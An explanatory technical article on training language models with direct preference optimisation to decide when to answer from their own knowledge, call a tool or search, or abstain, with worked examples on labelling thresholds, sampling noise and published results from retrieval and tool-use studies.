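# Using preference optimisation to teach language models when to rely on their own knowledge, and what it does to accuracy

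## Knowledge boundaries and direct preference optimisation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold a great deal of factual information from the training text. Many models can also search the web or run code, so they can answer a question from their weights, get help, or decline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way to train a model to make this choice. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the weights to make it more probable relative to the worse one.

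In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

If the question had been about a film star, the date would probably have occurred often enough in the training text for the model to give it unaided. Internal knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what a model can answer correctly from its weights alone. For Kalai's birthday, the model could instead make a tool call. It writes a structured request, such as the name of a search function and some search words, and the software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding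 them to the prompt before the model answers. Some systems do this for every question, without the model deciding whether to. The model could also abstain, usually by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats it as a spectrum that includes hedged half-answers and refusals of harmful requests. Here the term means only declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

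### What a model knows and how it acts

The knowledge boundary is the division between questions a model can answer reliably from internal knowledge and those it cannot. The division is blurred, because a model may produce a fact under one wording of the question and miss it under another. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if at least one wording elicits the right answer with a probability above a set threshold, which is greater than one half. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a parametric boundary, which includes any fact that at least one wording could elicit, from an outward boundary, which includes only facts the model gets right on every wording tested. The outward boundary is more useful for deciding when to look something up, since a user normally asks a question only once.

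A model may or may not know a fact, and may or may not act as if it does, which gives four combinations. The labels below come from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), where IK stands for "I know" and IDK for "I don't know". The second half of each label shows whether the model knows the answer, and the first half shows whether it acts accordingly. For instance, IK-IDK means "I know that I don't know".

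| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **It knows** | Known known (IK-IK): a correct answer | Unknown known (IDK-IK): a needless refusal |
| **It does not know** | Unknown unknown (IDK-IDK): a confident wrong answer | Known unknown (IK-IDK): a justified refusal |

Cheng and colleagues assigned these names from the model's behaviour alone, although the names suggest some kind of introspection. They sampled ten answers to each question and, in their main set-up, marked the question as known only if all ten were right. Then they trained the model, asked again, and checked whether the reply contained a stock refusal. Any correct answer counts as a "known known", even a lucky guess on a question marked unknown, because the marks are used only to separate justified refusals from needless ones.

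If a tool call replaces the refusal in the table, the same two errors appear: getting unneeded help, and guessing when help was available. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, define tool overuse as calling a tool when internal knowledge suffices or when the call adds no information. They gave models a Python interpreter and mathematics problems, and found both errors in the same model. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, but often made no call on those it solved unaided less than 20% of the time.

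The errors differ in what they cost. A needless look-up wastes time and money, and can even spoil an answer the model would have got right by cluttering its context. A needless refusal withholds a correct answer. A confident guess leaves the user with a falsehood and no warning. Zeng and colleagues turn the tool decision into an inequality: a call is worth making only if

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{memory}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{memory}})$$

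where *R* is the value of a correct answer, *C* the cost of each route, and λ how much that cost matters. If training puts no price on calls, λ is zero and the tiniest gain in reliability justifies one.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns zero. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − τ, so the model should answer only when *p* exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of about −0.85. Under ordinary marking, where a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the same guess is better than abstaining because it has a one in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use ordinary marking, and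 that developers who optimise for them therefore train models to guess.

### Accuracy, the choice to answer, and calibration

Both rules depend on the probability of being right, so a system that follows them exactly can still make mistakes if it estimates that probability badly. Training therefore has three separate things to change: how many answers are correct, when the model answers unaided, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

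Two models can have similar accuracy but differ greatly in how often they answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and o4-mini 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and o4-mini only 1%, so their error rates were 26% and 75%. Researchers describe this behaviour using coverage, the share of questions a system answers (here 48% and 99%), and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong (about 54% and 76%). Because these are two different models rather than one model before and after training, the comparison does not show that any particular method caused the difference. It also does not show how many of the declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered correctly.

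Larger comparisons show the same split. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models without tools 6,000 specialist questions and told them to answer only if confident. They reported accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort reached 39% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku reached only 16% accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like this may suit work with tools, because they can recognise which questions they need help with.

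Accuracy has since risen a great deal, but ranking models by accuracy still gives a different order from ranking them by hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. This fits OpenAI's remark that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits, because a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. However, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the accuracy figure.

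A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. This differs from good judgement about when to answer. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. Confidence can also be useful when calibration is poor. If a model gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones, a cut-off at 95% separates them perfectly. Terven and colleagues therefore distinguish three operations: learning a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, converting the score into a probability, and setting the threshold for releasing an answer. A training method can improve one of these without changing the others.

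### How DPO works

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual procedure for training on preferences. In the usual procedure, developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have people mark the better one in each pair, and train a separate network, the reward model, to score the better one higher. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

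The reward model rests on an assumption about preferences known as the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen one depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The RL stage then looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward, minus β times its divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model. That copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution:

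$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the probability of each response under the reference model, scale it up or down according to its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the equation backwards and solving for the reward:

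$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another on the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it drops out. Only the language model and its reference copy remain. The DPO loss for one pair, which training makes as small as possible on average, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

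where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\Delta_w$ belongs to the chosen response and $\Delta_l$ to the rejected one. The fraction compares how probable a response is now with how probable it was at the start. Its logarithm, the log-ratio Δ, is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less so. Multiplied by β, it acts as an implicit reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for an obscure person's birthday, the chosen response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is a made-up "10 September". The reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 5% and the rejected one 20%. Training starts from the same weights, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the two probabilities have swapped after some updates, the log-ratios are log 4 and −log 4, a difference of 2.77.

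| | "I don't know" | "10 September" | Gap in log-ratios | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Later | 20% | 5% | 2.77 | 0.564 | 0.223 |

If training multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by sixteen, relative to the reference model, the implicit rewards at β = 0.5 give the chosen response an 80% chance of winning the comparison. At β = 0.1 the same change gives only 57%, and reaching 80% would take a factor of about a million. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

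Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. In the example, with β = 0.5, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The weight matters because a cruder method that pushed one response up and the other down without it produced summaries made up largely of the word "when", repeated. Even with this weight, the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios.

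DPO is simpler and needs less compute than standard RL training because it removes the reward model and the RL loop. The model does not have to generate text during training. Each step needs only the probabilities that two networks assign to the preference pairs, which can be stored in a fixed file. The loss takes about ten lines of code. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also lists stability as an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare machine summaries with human-written ones, and it preferred DPO's about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard RL algorithm. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they tested them on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, not on whether a model can learn when to answer.

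### What a preference pair leaves out

In work on knowledge boundaries, preference labels usually come from checking answers rather than from people's taste. When the model knows the answer to a question, Cheng and colleagues mark a correct answer as chosen and "I don't know" as rejected. When it doesn't, they mark "I don't know" as chosen and a wrong answer as rejected. Zeng and colleagues pair correct solutions that use few tool calls against solutions that use many.

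A pair of this kind records which response is better, but not how likely the model is to be right. If the model gets one question right 2% of the time and another 45% of the time, and both rates fall below the developer's threshold, both questions produce the same pair, with "I don't know" as the preferred response. Under the strict rule of ten correct answers out of ten, a question the model gets right nine times in ten also produces this pair.

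Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward for every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Preference pairs can therefore establish that declining is better than guessing on a particular prompt, but they cannot place the guess on a scale that applies across prompts, which an estimate such as "45% likely to be right" requires.

Many preference pairs taken together could recover some of the lost information. Suppose a developer skips the threshold, and the answer beats "I don't know" in 70% of the pairs for a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. The fitted gap in reward is then log(7/3), which encodes the 70%. But the formula for the best model multiplies the reference odds of answering by (7/3)^(1/β), or nearly 4,800 at β = 0.1, so a model that began at even odds would answer almost every time. That may well be right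 at 70%, but the model would also do so at 95%, and nothing in the pairs would teach it to word its answers differently in the two cases.

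## Measuring what the model knows and setting a threshold

Before developers can build preference pairs, they need to label each training question as known or unknown. The usual method is to switch off search and other tools, ask the model the same question many times, and grade each answer against a reference answer, either by matching the text or by asking another model whether the two mean the same thing. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, has to be above zero, because at zero the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. The share of correct answers estimates the model's accuracy on that question, and developers label the question as known if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold and unknown if it doesn't.

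The same behaviour can get three different labels depending on the threshold. Suppose a model names the capital of Burkina Faso correctly in seven samples out of ten. Under Cheng and colleagues' strict rule of ten out of ten, the question is unknown. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) classifies a fact as known if at least 75% of answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise, so this one would be weak. Zeng and colleagues, who drew 1,024 samples per problem for their tool-use experiment, count a problem as within the model's ability if even one sample is right, so this question would qualify.

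### Sampling noise

If the model's true accuracy on a question is *p*, the probability that *k* independent samples are all correct is *p*ᵏ. For ten samples at a true accuracy of 0.8, this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the strict rule labels about 89% of such questions unknown. The table compares this rule with a looser one that requires at least eight correct answers out of ten.

| True accuracy | Labelled unknown if all ten must be right | Labelled unknown if eight must be right |
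|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| 0.80 | 89.3% | 32.2% |
| 0.95 | 40.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | under 0.1% |

The strict rule also accepts some questions the model only partly knows. A model that answers a question correctly 74% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

The standard error, the typical gap between the measured share and the true accuracy, is

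$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

At a true accuracy of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.016 with 1,024. Ten times the precision takes about a hundred times the computation, so most developers accept noisy labels.

Aijaz and colleagues measured how noisy the labels are. They drew eight samples for each of 791,060 little-known facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, from five open-weight models. For one model, Gemma-4-12B, they then resampled and relabelled 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known facts, but for only 59.6% of the weak ones. Sampling noise alone could explain much of this. A fact with a true accuracy of exactly 25% sits on the lower edge of the weak band, and eight samples place it in that band only 63% of the time. The figure for unknown facts may also make the method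 look more reliable than it is, because for more than nine in ten of those facts none of the eight samples was right. A training set with more half-known questions would probably have less stable labels.

The same experiment suggests a way to reduce computing time. When a single sample was wrong, the label based on all eight samples was also "unknown" 91–97% of the time. Separating known from weak facts took more samples. The label based on one sample matched the eight-sample label for 57–79% of these facts, and the label based on four matched it for 88–94%. The four came from the same eight, so they would agree less well with a fresh set. Aijaz and colleagues therefore propose taking one sample for every fact, then taking more only for the facts the model got right. For Gemma-4-12B, this cuts the time on an eight-GPU machine from about 39 hours to about 7.

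### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

Developers need reference answers to grade the samples, but often lack them. They can instead measure how much the samples agree with each other, assuming that consistent answers reflect knowledge.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used both kinds of label in a method they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They sorted arithmetic questions, which a calculator can check, into those the model always, sometimes or never got right. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they ignored the answer key and counted how often the model gave its most common answer. If that answer made up more than half of the samples, they marked answering as better than refusing. If it made up less than half, they marked refusing as better.

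They then trained reward models on these labels and tested whether the models could pick the better response to new GSM8K questions, where guessing would be right half the time. A reward model trained only on general helpfulness data picked correctly 51.6% of the time. Adding the agreement labels raised this to 53.4%, and adding the checked arithmetic labels as well raised it to 67.1%. They attribute the poor result without the arithmetic labels to noise in the agreement labels. But they had 10,000 arithmetic questions and only 2,000 from GSM8K, so the amount of data may also have mattered.

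Agreement between samples does not reveal an error when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples vary in meaning, could detect wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it ranked an inconsistent error as more suspect than a correct answer 88% of the time. It did so for self-consistent errors 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

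Larger models do not seem to solve this problem. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. When a stronger model's answers are labelled by agreement, confident mistakes could therefore make up a larger share of the errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of that agreement came from the position of the multiple-choice options. A second model may help, because self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B made them on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did.

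### Deriving the thresholds

The threshold should depend on what the model can do instead of answering from memory. Take the value of a right answer as 1. If the model is right with probability *p* from memory and *q* with a tool, and the tool costs *k* more to use, Zeng and colleagues' inequality for tool calls reduces to

$$q - p > k, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < q - k$$

If search leads to a right answer 90% of the time and carries a penalty equal to a tenth of the reward for a right answer, the model should search whenever its own accuracy is below 80%. If search leads to a right answer only 60% of the time, with the same penalty, the threshold drops to 50%. With the same 70% accuracy on a question, the model should therefore search in the first case and answer unaided in the second.

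A tool can also lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that a Python interpreter tended to make Qwen3-8B less accurate on problems it solved unaided more than about 80% of the time, so calling it on those problems would be a mistake even if the calls used no extra resources. They acknowledge that their 1,024 samples cannot determine an exact threshold for calling a tool. The inequality would lead us to expect this, since sampling without tools measures only *p*.

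For abstention, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and declining earns 0. Answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should abstain when its confidence is below a threshold that depends on how many points a mistake loses compared with what a right answer earns. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a mistake loses three times as much, the threshold is 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule to work out the penalty from the threshold. An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence *t* should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. For a threshold of 0.75, that is 3 points. Their preprint gives 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 0.67. Terven and colleagues' scoring rule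 is equivalent but uses a different scale, and their threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a penalty of about 5.7 points.

When a model can answer, search or decline, the two rules combine. Searching is now worth *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *k*, and it beats answering from memory when *q* − *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *c*). The penalty for mistakes makes even small gains in reliability worth buying. With *c* = 3 and *k* = 0.1:

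| Search is right | Value of searching | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.5 | Answer from memory if *p* is above 0.875, otherwise search |
| 70% of the time | −0.3 | Answer from memory if *p* is above 0.75, otherwise decline |

This assumes that the model must answer once it has searched. If it could search and then decline, searching would be worth more.

By this reasoning, a ten-out-of-ten rule suits only settings where mistakes are very harmful. In other settings, it marks many questions for refusal that the model should answer. This affects Cheng and colleagues' refusal training.

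### A fixed threshold for retrieval

In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model, the Knowledge Boundary Model, to decide whether the system should search Google before answering each question. To label the training data, they drew 30 answers per question and marked the question as known if its score reached a fixed threshold of 0.9.

They chose such a high threshold because, when the answering model was already right more than 80% of the time, a good search could raise its accuracy only from 0.8 to 1, whereas misleading results could lower it from 1 to 0. On a Chinese question set, most of the cases where retrieval did harm were in this range.

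They made one set of labels from accuracy and another from a "certainty" score, which needs no answer key. It uses the entropy *H* of the sampled answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the different answers given:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 m}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i \log_2 P_i$$

Here *m* is the number of different answers and $P_i$ is the share of samples giving answer *i*. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64, but a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for certainty than for accuracy. If 29 of the 30 samples agree, the formula gives a certainty of only 0.79, so a question passes only if all 30 agree. This may be why the version trained on certainty labels searched more often.

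| System, averaged over 11 datasets | Questions searched | Score | Score if the same share were searched at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 53.4 | |
| Always search | 100% | 79.2 | |
| Accuracy labels | 67.5% | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Certainty labels | 86.5% | 79.2 | 77.7 |

Using the accuracy labels removed about a third of the searches and lowered the score by 0.4 points. Skipping the same number of searches at random would have lowered it by 4.5 points, which shows that the labels were informative. Average time per question fell by only 11%, from 2.5 to 2.2 seconds.

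The labels were less useful to other models. Zhang and colleagues attached the same Knowledge Boundary Model, built around Qwen2-7B, to Llama-3-70B. On the Chinese question set, accuracy rose from 48.7% without search to 77.9%, but always searching would have given 90.9%. The labels probably led Llama to answer from memory when only Qwen knew the fact. Aijaz and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Across models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of those unknown to either, but for known facts the overlap was only 16–61%. Developers could perhaps reuse another model's list of obscure facts it doesn't know, but they need to measure what their own model knows.

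### Efficient tool calling and the uncertain middle

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, object to fixed labels because a label settles whether to use a tool before anyone knows what the tool will cost. They see a wide uncertain region between questions the model clearly knows and questions it clearly does not, where the right action depends on that cost. For example, an estimated accuracy of 0.6 might justify a cheap calculation but not an expensive search. They therefore keep the estimated accuracy as a number and choose the cut-off afterwards.

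They estimate the boundary either by grading repeated samples against known answers ("absolute" estimation) or by measuring how much the samples vary ("consistency-based" estimation). In implicit modelling, the first of two training methods, they rank the training questions by these estimates and teach the model to answer those above a cut-off and call a tool for the rest. This requires training a new model for each tool price. In explicit modelling, the second method, the model states a confidence with each answer, and the system calls a tool if the confidence is too low. One trained model can then work for any tool price, but it has to write an answer and a confidence before the system can decide whether to call the tool.

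They say the model should prefer a correct answer without a tool, then a correct answer with one, then a wrong answer without one, and last a wrong answer with one. However, they trained it by supervised fine-tuning, which uses only examples to imitate, so the experiment tests the labels and not direct preference optimisation (DPO).

They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B three tools: a calculator for arithmetic, a search system for TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), and a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, for competition mathematics. They used 10,000 training examples by default. Each cell below shows Llama's accuracy, then the share of questions on which it called the tool. The trained versions use implicit modelling.

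| | Arithmetic | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls | 63.0%, 0% | 62.5%, 0% | 51.4%, 0% |
| Always calls | 99.0%, 100% | 95.8%, 100% | 96.2%, 100% |
| Untrained, chooses freely | 90.3%, 75.0% | 89.5%, 78.0% | 73.1%, 50.1% |
| Trained on agreement | 80.1%, 30.9% | 77.0%, 25.1% | 84.4%, 51.6% |
| Trained on graded answers | 96.7%, 45.2% | 91.1%, 42.3% | 93.1%, 55.5% |

The model trained on graded answers made at least two-fifths fewer tool calls than the untrained model on arithmetic and trivia, and was still more accurate. On mathematics, it called the tool slightly more often and its accuracy was 20 points higher, which suggests that the untrained model had been calling the tool on the wrong problems. Qwen showed the same pattern. The untrained models called tools at nearly the same rate whether a question was easy or hard for them, while the trained models made fewer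 calls on questions they could answer more accurately on their own.

To compare systems that make different numbers of calls, Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty α from accuracy for each call. They set α at 0.2 for the calculator, 0.4 for search and 0.6 for the larger model. Llama then scored higher with graded answers than with agreement on all three tasks, with 87.7 against 73.9 on arithmetic, 74.2 against 67.0 on trivia and 59.8 against 53.6 on mathematics. The advantage was smaller for Qwen with explicit modelling, which scored 77.4 on mathematics with graded answers and 76.5 with agreement. Qwen would have scored 74.9 on mathematics without ever calling the tool, so the tool added little to its score at this penalty.

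The ranking depends heavily on α, which was chosen by judgement. On TriviaQA, Llama was 4.7 points less accurate than when it always searched, but it avoided searching on 57.7% of questions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.08, so if avoiding a search is worth less than about 8% of a right answer, this model does worse overall than one that always searches. A model trained with that lower value might do better.

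The search results were also unrealistically good, because the researchers kept only passages that contained the correct answer and used ChatGPT to remove misleading ones. Always searching therefore gave 95.8% accuracy. With a penalty of 0.4 per search, the model should search whenever its accuracy without searching is below about 0.56. Zhang and colleagues' always-searching system used ordinary Google results and scored 84.6% on the same dataset, though with a different model. That accuracy would lower the threshold to about 0.45.

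### Grading errors, wording and stale labels

Taking more samples reduces random noise but doesn't correct a faulty grader. Aijaz and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference text. When they checked these marks against two language models that judged meaning, the error rate was between 4.6% and 13.4%, depending on the model tested, and most errors were right answers marked wrong. In a pilot, adding alternative names and spellings to the answer key raised the number of known facts in English from 6 to 30 out of 200. Grading errors have a larger effect when the threshold is strict. If a grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in twenty at random, a question the model always gets right will fail a test requiring ten correct answers out of ten 40% of the time. If the key lacks the spelling the model uses, the question will fail every time.

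Repeated sampling also tests only one wording of a question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rewrote each question up to 30 ways without adding hints. Between 18% and 24% of the errors that had looked like missing knowledge became correct answers under at least one rewording. The labels stabilised at about ten rewordings and agreed well with those from the full set. Sampling once from each of ten wordings would take about as much compute as sampling ten times from one, and would capture variation from both sampling and wording.

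The measurement also depends on the model's settings. When Aijaz and colleagues let Gemma-4-12B reason before answering, the share of Arabic facts that counted as known rose from 6.5% to 9.0%. Developers should therefore measure a model in the mode people will use.

One response to doubtful labels is to avoid training on them. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a method that trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate known from unknown questions, then uses it to select a cleaner subset for fine-tuning. This is almost the opposite of Xu and colleagues' approach, because the uncertain questions the method tries to remove are the ones where a tool's price should determine whether the model uses it.

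Even accurate labels can go out of date, because they describe the model before training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that after Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on the multiple-choice questions it answered best, its correctness improved on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. A refusal label made before training would teach the model to decline some questions it had become able to answer. The result does not show how many questions crossed the threshold, so the size of the problem is unclear. Training can also change how the model responds to questions it has learned nothing about. In *SEAT* (2025), fine-tuning the same model on one set of invented facts made it answer questions it had previously declined about a different invented set.

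The labels can be refreshed by measuring again during training, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) covers a related task, in which a model learns to predict its own responses. Refreshing the labels every 30 to 125 steps added 25–60% to the training time without improving quality, because the model had changed too little after about 250 steps. Longer training might give a different result.

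Refreshing the labels is riskier when they come from agreement among the model's own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own current answers, and training increasingly rewarded agreement even when the answers were wrong. Using majority answers from a fixed copy of the starting model instead gave similar performance and steadier training.

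## Building the preference pairs

Once the questions are labelled, what goes into each preference pair depends on what the model could do instead of answering from memory.

| Choice | The model knows the answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or a tool | Chosen: a correct solution with no call. Rejected: a correct solution with a needless call | Chosen: a call that leads to the right answer. Rejected: a wrong unaided answer |
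| Memory or retrieval | Chosen: answering at once. Rejected: a request to search | Chosen: a request to search. Rejected: answering at once |
| Answering or abstaining | Chosen: the correct answer. Rejected: "I don't know" | Chosen: "I don't know". Rejected: a wrong answer |

Take a model that has a calculator and a search engine and may also decline. As in the earlier example, a right answer earns 1, a mistake costs 3, a tool call costs 0.1 and declining earns 0. Four invented questions then give these pairs:

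| Question | Right from memory | Right with the tool | Score from memory | Score with the tool | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 12 × 12? | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.9 | "144" | A calculator call |
| Who is the mayor of Tromsø? | 0% | 90% | −3.0 | 0.5 | A search | An invented name |
| What is my neighbour's cat called? | 0% | 0% | −3.0 | −3.1 | "I don't know" | "Whiskers" |
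| When did the Tay Bridge collapse? | 70% | 90% | −0.2 | 0.5 | A search | A year from memory |

It is hard to choose a rejected response for the Tay Bridge question. The bridge fell in 1879, and the model gives that year in seven of ten samples. If the developer uses one of those seven as the rejected response, training makes a true statement less likely. If the developer uses "1880" instead, the model can lower its loss by learning that 1880 is wrong, which teaches it little about when to search.

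None of the four pairs has "I don't know" as the rejected response, so they don't discourage the model from giving that answer to every question. Adding a pair with "144" as the preferred response and "I don't know" as the rejected one would help.

### DeepRAG

*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built retrieval pairs for questions that need several facts. Its model breaks a question into smaller ones, called subqueries, and writes them one at a time. It answers each subquery either from internal knowledge or after searching Wikipedia.

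A binary tree search determines which retrievals a question needs. Every subquery has two branches, one for answering directly and one for retrieving a passage and then answering, so three subqueries give up to eight paths. The algorithm keeps the unfinished paths in a queue and always extends the one with the fewest retrievals so far. When a path ends in a final answer, the algorithm compares it with the reference answer. It stops at the first correct path, which uses as few retrievals as any other correct path it could have found. If no path within the length limit gives the correct answer, it discards the question.

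The first training stage is imitation. Guan and colleagues ran the search on 4,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets whose questions combine facts from several articles, then fine-tuned the model on the paths the search returned. The loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

The preference stage used 1,000 questions from each dataset and ran the search again with the fine-tuned model. Each subquery on the best path gave one pair, in which the action the path took is preferred over the one it did not take. If the path answered the first subquery from memory and searched for the second, the question gives one pair favouring memory and one favouring retrieval. A direct answer begins with "Intermediate answer:" and a retrieval with "Let's search the question in Wikipedia", so the two responses in a pair differ from their opening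 words. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

The labels are rougher than those from repeated sampling. The algorithm draws only one direct answer per subquery, so a lucky guess can produce a pair that favours memory. If a search on either of two subqueries would have been enough, the label for each depends on which path the algorithm reaches first. The method also barely penalises searching, because it prefers a correct path to a wrong one however many retrievals it uses, and counts retrievals only to choose between correct paths.

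Guan and colleagues tested both stages on the two training datasets and three others: CAG, whose questions have answers that change over time; PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects; and WebQuestions, whose answers come from a database and may be missing from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The last row averages these scores with F1 scores, which give partial credit to answers that share some words with the reference.

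| | Llama-3-8B, imitation | Llama-3-8B, preference | Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation | Qwen-2.5-7B, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.10 | 40.70 | 30.40 | 32.10 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.20 | 48.10 | 32.00 | 40.40 |
| CAG | 50.47 | 52.96 | 47.98 | 51.09 |
| PopQA | 43.60 | 42.50 | 37.50 | 40.60 |
| WebQuestions | 30.00 | 32.70 | 23.90 | 24.20 |
| Average with F1 | 45.38 | 47.67 | 38.59 | 41.62 |

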